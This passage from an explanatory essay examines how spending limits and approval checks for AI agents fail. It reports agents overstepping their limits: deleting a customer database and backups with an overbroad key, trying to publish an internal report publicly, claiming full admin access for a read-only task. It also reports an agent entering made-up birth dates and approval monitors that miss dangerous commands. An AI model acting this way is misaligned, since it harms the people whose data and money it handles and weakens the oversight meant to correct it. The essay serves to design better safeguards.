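| Monthly bill from the cleaning company | $2,400 | 0.999 | 0.9 | $0.24 | No |
| Paper and coffee | $180 | 0.99 | 0.8 | $0.36 | No |
| Gift cards | $60 | 0.70 | 0 | $18.00 | Yes |
| Ink subscription, $19 a month for 24 months | $456 | 0.97 | 0 | $13.68 | Yes |
| Replacement chairs | $1,200 | 0.90 | 0.8 | $24.00 | Yes |

The agent should pay the cleaning bill without asking, even though it takes 30% of the month's budget. The office has a signed contract for that amount, the invoice matches it, and the cleaning company would credit most of an overpayment to the next bill. p is so high because of the contract. If the agent knew only that the office had paid similar bills for 18 months, a p of 0.95 would be more realistic. The expected loss would then be $12, and the agent should ask once for permission that also covers later bills. It should also ask if the invoice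 is for $2,900. Only the extra $500 would be in doubt, but with p at 0.8 for that part, the expected loss would be $10.

An employee has asked for gift cards as a present for a volunteer. They cost less than 1% of the budget, but the office has never bought gift cards, and it can't get the money back once someone has used them. The expected loss is six times the cost of asking.

With a flat limit of $500, the agent would get both of these payments wrong. It would interrupt the manager every month about the cleaning bill and buy the gift cards without asking. It would also start the ink subscription without asking, even if it added up all 24 months of payments.

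Following the rule saves a modest amount. Suppose the agent makes 40 payments a month, including the three that need sign-off, and the expected loss on each of the other 37 averages $0.30. Asking about every payment would cost $120 in the manager's time. Never asking would lead to expected losses of about $67. Following the rule would cost about $20, made up of $9 for the three questions and about $11 in expected losses on the other payments.

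A payment system can't estimate p for each purchase, so the manager has to turn the results into limits that it can enforce:

1. The agent may pay a company with a contract on file once a month, up to the contract amount.
2. It may spend up to $1,000 per task on ordinary supplies from approved sellers that accept returns. The total for the month may not exceed the highest month of the previous year.
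3. It must ask about anything else over $10, including every new subscription and every purchase without a refund.
4. The card holds $8,000 at the start of the month, and only the manager can add more.

When the agent asks, the manager needs enough information to give a useful answer. AWS recommends that a request describe the action, the agent's reasoning, the likely impact and what the agent has done so far. For the ink, the request should give the $456 total as well as the $19 monthly price. The manager might then refuse the subscription, approve the chairs, and tell the agent that it may buy up to $100 of gift cards every December. The agent would then have a stated limit, like Barrett's babysitter with a $2,000 budget, and wouldn't need to ask about the gift cards next year.

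## How money limits on AI agents fail

The office manager's limits work only if serious mistakes cost money, something adds up the small payments, the agent knows what a job will cost, the manager reads what she approves, and last year's numbers still suit this year's office. Each of these assumptions has failed in incidents or experiments since 2025.

### Serious acts with no price

Late in April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Crane, identifies the agent as Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A single request to Railway, the company that hosted the data, removed the database and its backups. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that three months of customer data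 disappeared in nine seconds. The request cost nothing, so no spending limit would have prevented it.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's version of events in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was working on an unrelated problem and treated deletion as a step toward fixing it. It found a key on the user's computer that gave access to everything in the account, and Railway's system carried out the deletion request as it would have carried out a person's. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway later restored the data, apparently in full.

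Railway's website gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the direct route the agent used had no such delay. Railway (2026) has since added one. In the ask-or-act formula, the delay raises r, the recoverable share of the loss, from almost nothing to almost everything if someone notices in time. A narrower key would also have helped, but Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's setup process made the broadest key the easiest to create.

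An undo period offers little protection when an agent publishes something. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which Claude, after failing to upload a report to an internal drive, tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check blocked the attempt. Without the check, Anthropic could have taken the page down but couldn't have recalled any copies. A check before publication should therefore consider who will be able to see the result, and Anthropic's now takes into account whether the destination for code is public, private or trusted.

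Other acts that cost little are serious because of whom they affect. In August 2026, Luna, an AI agent that manages a store in San Francisco, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). The decision may have been fair, but someone first had to remind Luna of a policy it had written itself. A dismissal also saves wages, so it would move Luna's spending further below a limit.

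A contract's legality can also matter more than its price. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second phase of an experiment in which Claude models ran a small office shop. The shop's two main agents, running on Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, were ready to agree to a $260 contract fixing the price of 400 pounds of onions for January delivery. A staff member noticed that a 1958 law bans such contracts.

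A limit can still work if it counts something other than dollars. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the agent mishandled junctions, which are links that make one folder appear inside another. A cap on the number of files the agent could delete per command would probably have stopped it, but wouldn't protect a single irreplaceable file.

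### Small payments that add up

In April 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by letting them run businesses, put an agent based on Google's Gemini in charge of a café in Stockholm with a budget of $21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reported that within about a month the agent had spent over $16,000 and taken in $5,700. It had ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Setup costs explain part of the spending, but an Andon Labs employee suspected that older orders had dropped out of the limited text the agent could consider, so it no longer had a record of what it had bought. A running total kept outside the agent's memory would have shown how much it was spending, and a stock list would have shown what it had already bought.

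*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) measured how often AI agents pay twice for the same data. Twelve models bought data from simulated sellers, using real digital currency and a small budget for each of 80 tasks. When a seller asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, the agents paid again in 52 of 108 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine such requests, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. Chen, Hsieh and Fu work for BlockRun, whose service they used to run the models. Each model tried each task only once, so small differences between models mean little, but the difference between the two Claude models is unlikely to be due to chance.

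In one task with a budget of $0.024, a seller asked a second time for its $0.001 fee for a company filing. Sonnet paid again and finished the task at $0.013. Opus refused, bought the filing from another seller for $0.010, and finished at $0.022. Both stayed within the budget. Sonnet's mistake arguably left the client better off this time, but an agent that pays whenever a seller asks could keep paying repeated charges. Sonnet also passed all 27 tasks that mainly tested whether it could work within a budget, but only 7 of the 26 that involved dishonest sellers. No practical dollar limit would catch a second charge of a tenth of a cent. Chen and colleagues recommend checking each charge against receipts and listed prices before paying.

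Agents may also retry a request that returns an error or no answer, perhaps hundreds of times. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 110 reports of poor cost control from 21 open-source projects, including 63 confirmed overruns. Retry loops were the largest group, with 27 reports, although two people sorting the reports agreed only moderately on the groups. A loop cost one user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, $235 in four days, and the largest reported loss was about $2,150. Because Khan searched specifically for such cases, the collection shows that they recur but not how common they are.

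A cap on total spending limits the damage from a loop. A cap on the number of attempts is a poor substitute because attempts differ in cost. In Khan's tests, attempt limits missed a dollar cap by a factor of about 14 in the worst case. The payment system can also give each intended purchase a reference number and reject a second charge with the same number, so a retry is harmless.

An agent can lose money without paying anything out. In the first phase of the shop experiment, in early 2025, customers persuaded Claude Sonnet 3.7 to issue many discount codes, and it gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend*. For the second phase, Anthropic added an AI manager to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, which offset some of the savings. A limit for an agent that sells things should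 cover revenue it gives up as well as money it pays out.

### Costs the agent has to estimate

An agent can ask before starting an expensive task only if it knows the task will be expensive. Agents have been bad at predicting even the cost of their own computing. AI companies charge for this computing by the token, a short piece of text. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 software repair problems, four times each, and tested how well the models could predict their own token use. The correlation between predicted and actual use never exceeded 0.39, and every model guessed too low. The most expensive run of a problem typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. These models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

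These errors were underestimates, unlike most errors in forecasting the total cost of regulations. Underestimates are more dangerous because a sign-off rule that depends on an estimate won't trigger if the estimate is too low. One fix is to keep revising the forecast during the run. *TokenCast* (2026) describes a method that uses the completed steps to estimate the cost of the remaining work. A simpler fix is to measure actual spending. The principal approves an estimate, and software stops the agent when it has spent, say, twice that amount.

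The limit may also leave out most of the cost. Chen and colleagues set budgets only for the data that agents bought. In a second set of tasks, made up of research questions, Claude Fable 5.2 spent an average of $0.0068 on data and $2.20 on computing, so the budget covered about 0.3% of the total. Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes a similar gap in a 24-hour test from July 2026. The agent's cash fell by $99.50, from $350 to $250.50, which was less than a quarter of the $447 loss that the lab reported.

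### Approvals that nobody reads

Before August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users for permission to run individual commands. Anthropic found that users approved 97% of these requests. Most were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users were careless. To test for carelessness, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests.

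The testers caught fewer dangerous commands as they received more approval requests. The results have limits, though none of them explains that decline. The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than people at their jobs. Anthropic published the results while it was replacing approval requests with an automated check, which gave it a reason to present manual approval as weak. A request to spend $1,200 on chairs is also easier to judge than a line of code.

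The ask-or-act formula assumes that the person who answers is always right. If the office manager caught only 13.6% of mistakes, asking her about the gift cards would avoid an expected loss of about $2.45 instead of $18. That is less than the $3 cost of asking, although the cost would also fall if she wasn't reading the questions, because she would spend less than three minutes on each.

People who tire of approval requests tend to turn them off, so a spending limit low enough to trigger many requests can end up having no effect. By June 2026, about half of users of the command-line version of Claude Code had written rules that approved some commands automatically, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks off.

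Raising the dollar limit fixes part of this by letting routine payments through. Asking people about larger decisions may also help. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, compared with 3% of individual commands, although some may just have preferred a different approach. A third fix is to have software screen requests first, as AWS recommends, so that people see only the doubtful ones. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the commands the company had used to test people, but it missed 116. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

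The screening software should not share the agent's weaknesses. In the shop experiment, the AI manager announced that every financial decision needed its approval, but it ran on the same model as the shopkeeper. It granted requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them.

### Limits that go out of date

If a limit is only outdated, changing the number can fix it completely. Khan's cap on computing costs relies on fixed provider prices during a session, so the software undercounts spending if prices rise. A cap can also become outdated when the model changes. Bai and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on the same problems, so a cap that suits GPT-5 could stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 partway through a job. The *Project Vend* shop grew from a single refrigerator in San Francisco to machines in three cities,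 and a weekly cap that suited the refrigerator would have held up ordinary restocking after the expansion.

The principal can tie the limit to the budget and give it an expiry date, as Florida State does with written delegations. The principal should also review the limit when the model changes, since Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 responded so differently to repeat charges. Records of past requests help set the new limit. AWS recommends logging who decided each request, when and why, and Stripe keeps a history of approvals and refusals. If a manager has approved 40 requests in a row, either the limit is too low or she has stopped reading them. A colleague could find out which by occasionally slipping in a request she should refuse, much as Anthropic did with its testers.

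### Matching the test to the mistake

The table applies four possible triggers for sign-off to some of these mistakes. The entries are rough judgments about whether each trigger would have made the agent stop and ask.

| Mistake | Money limit | Nobody can undo the act | The act is new for this agent | The act affects other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a customer database | No | Yes | Probably | Yes |
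| Publishing an internal report | No | Yes | Probably | Depends on the report |
| Dismissing a worker | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Agreeing to a $260 onion contract | Only below $260 | No | Yes | No |
| Ordering too many gloves and napkins | Yes, on the running total | No | No | No |
| Paying $0.001 twice | No | Yes, but so would every payment | No | No |

A test of whether an act is new to the agent works well on the acts that a money limit misses. But everything is new to an agent in its first week, and whether an act counts as new depends on how one describes it. In another case from inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and it chose a role with full administrative control of the account. Granting access may have been routine for the agent, but this role gave far more access than the task needed. The mismatch resembles one of Barrett's signs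 of overreach, the use of a minor provision to support a major power.

Principals can set some of these triggers without asking the agent to judge anything. For example, Stripe's customers can require approval whenever someone changes a bank account or invites a new administrator, neither of which has a price. But the irreversibility trigger would catch the second $0.001 payment only by stopping every digital-currency payment, so catching that payment alone requires the comparison with receipts.

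### The case for keeping a cap

Defenders of money limits still have a good argument even if all of this is true. A cap costs little to implement, software can check it without understanding the task, and it limits the loss even when the agent's judgment is wrong. It also works at any speed, whereas Kolt doubts that ordinary monitoring can keep up with agents that act very fast and on a large scale.

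Khan's experiments support the claim about software. A four-line counter kept a single agent within its cap in all 30 test runs, and a more elaborate version held the cap in 382 sessions with live models. The counter has to set aside money before each step, because software that checks afterward allows one step too many. If several agents spend from the same budget at once, they also need a counter that only one of them can change at a time. They overspent in all 30 runs without this restriction and in none with it. The cap is less reliable for models that reason at length before answering, because they can incur hidden charges that the software didn't set money aside for.

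Evidence from real businesses is thinner. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists 15 online businesses run by AI agents, all of which lost money. Losses ranged from $18 to $503 and totaled $2,742, excluding computing costs. Each business had $1,000 and ran for 77 hours, using Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 Neon, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. No business reached its cap, so the experiment didn't test whether the caps would hold. It does show why a backer would want a cap, since Andon Labs could let three models make poor decisions for three days while risking only $15,000 of starting capital. The caps had no effect on conduct that cost nothing, such as Gemini 4 Neon twice entering made-up birth dates on sign-up forms.

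A cap that is too low prevents useful work. When Khan set a cap below the cost of a single step, the software stayed within it by doing nothing. But a higher cap doesn't always improve results. Bai and colleagues found that success rates tended to level off at moderate cost, and that the most expensive runs often involved repeatedly viewing and editing the same files. Stopping those runs early would therefore usually lose little.

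Models that make fewer mistakes reduce the need for a cap but don't remove it. Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 made no payment or budget errors in Chen and colleagues' 80 payment tasks. But a model with an error rate of 3% or 4% could also complete 80 tasks without a mistake. At that rate, an office that makes 40 payments a month would average more than one mistake a month if its payments were about as hard as those tasks.

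The office manager should therefore keep the $8,000 balance on the agent's card. It limits what the agent can waste on purchases in a month, but it doesn't stop the agent from deleting the payroll records. To judge that risk, she has to check which files the agent can open and whether she could recover them.
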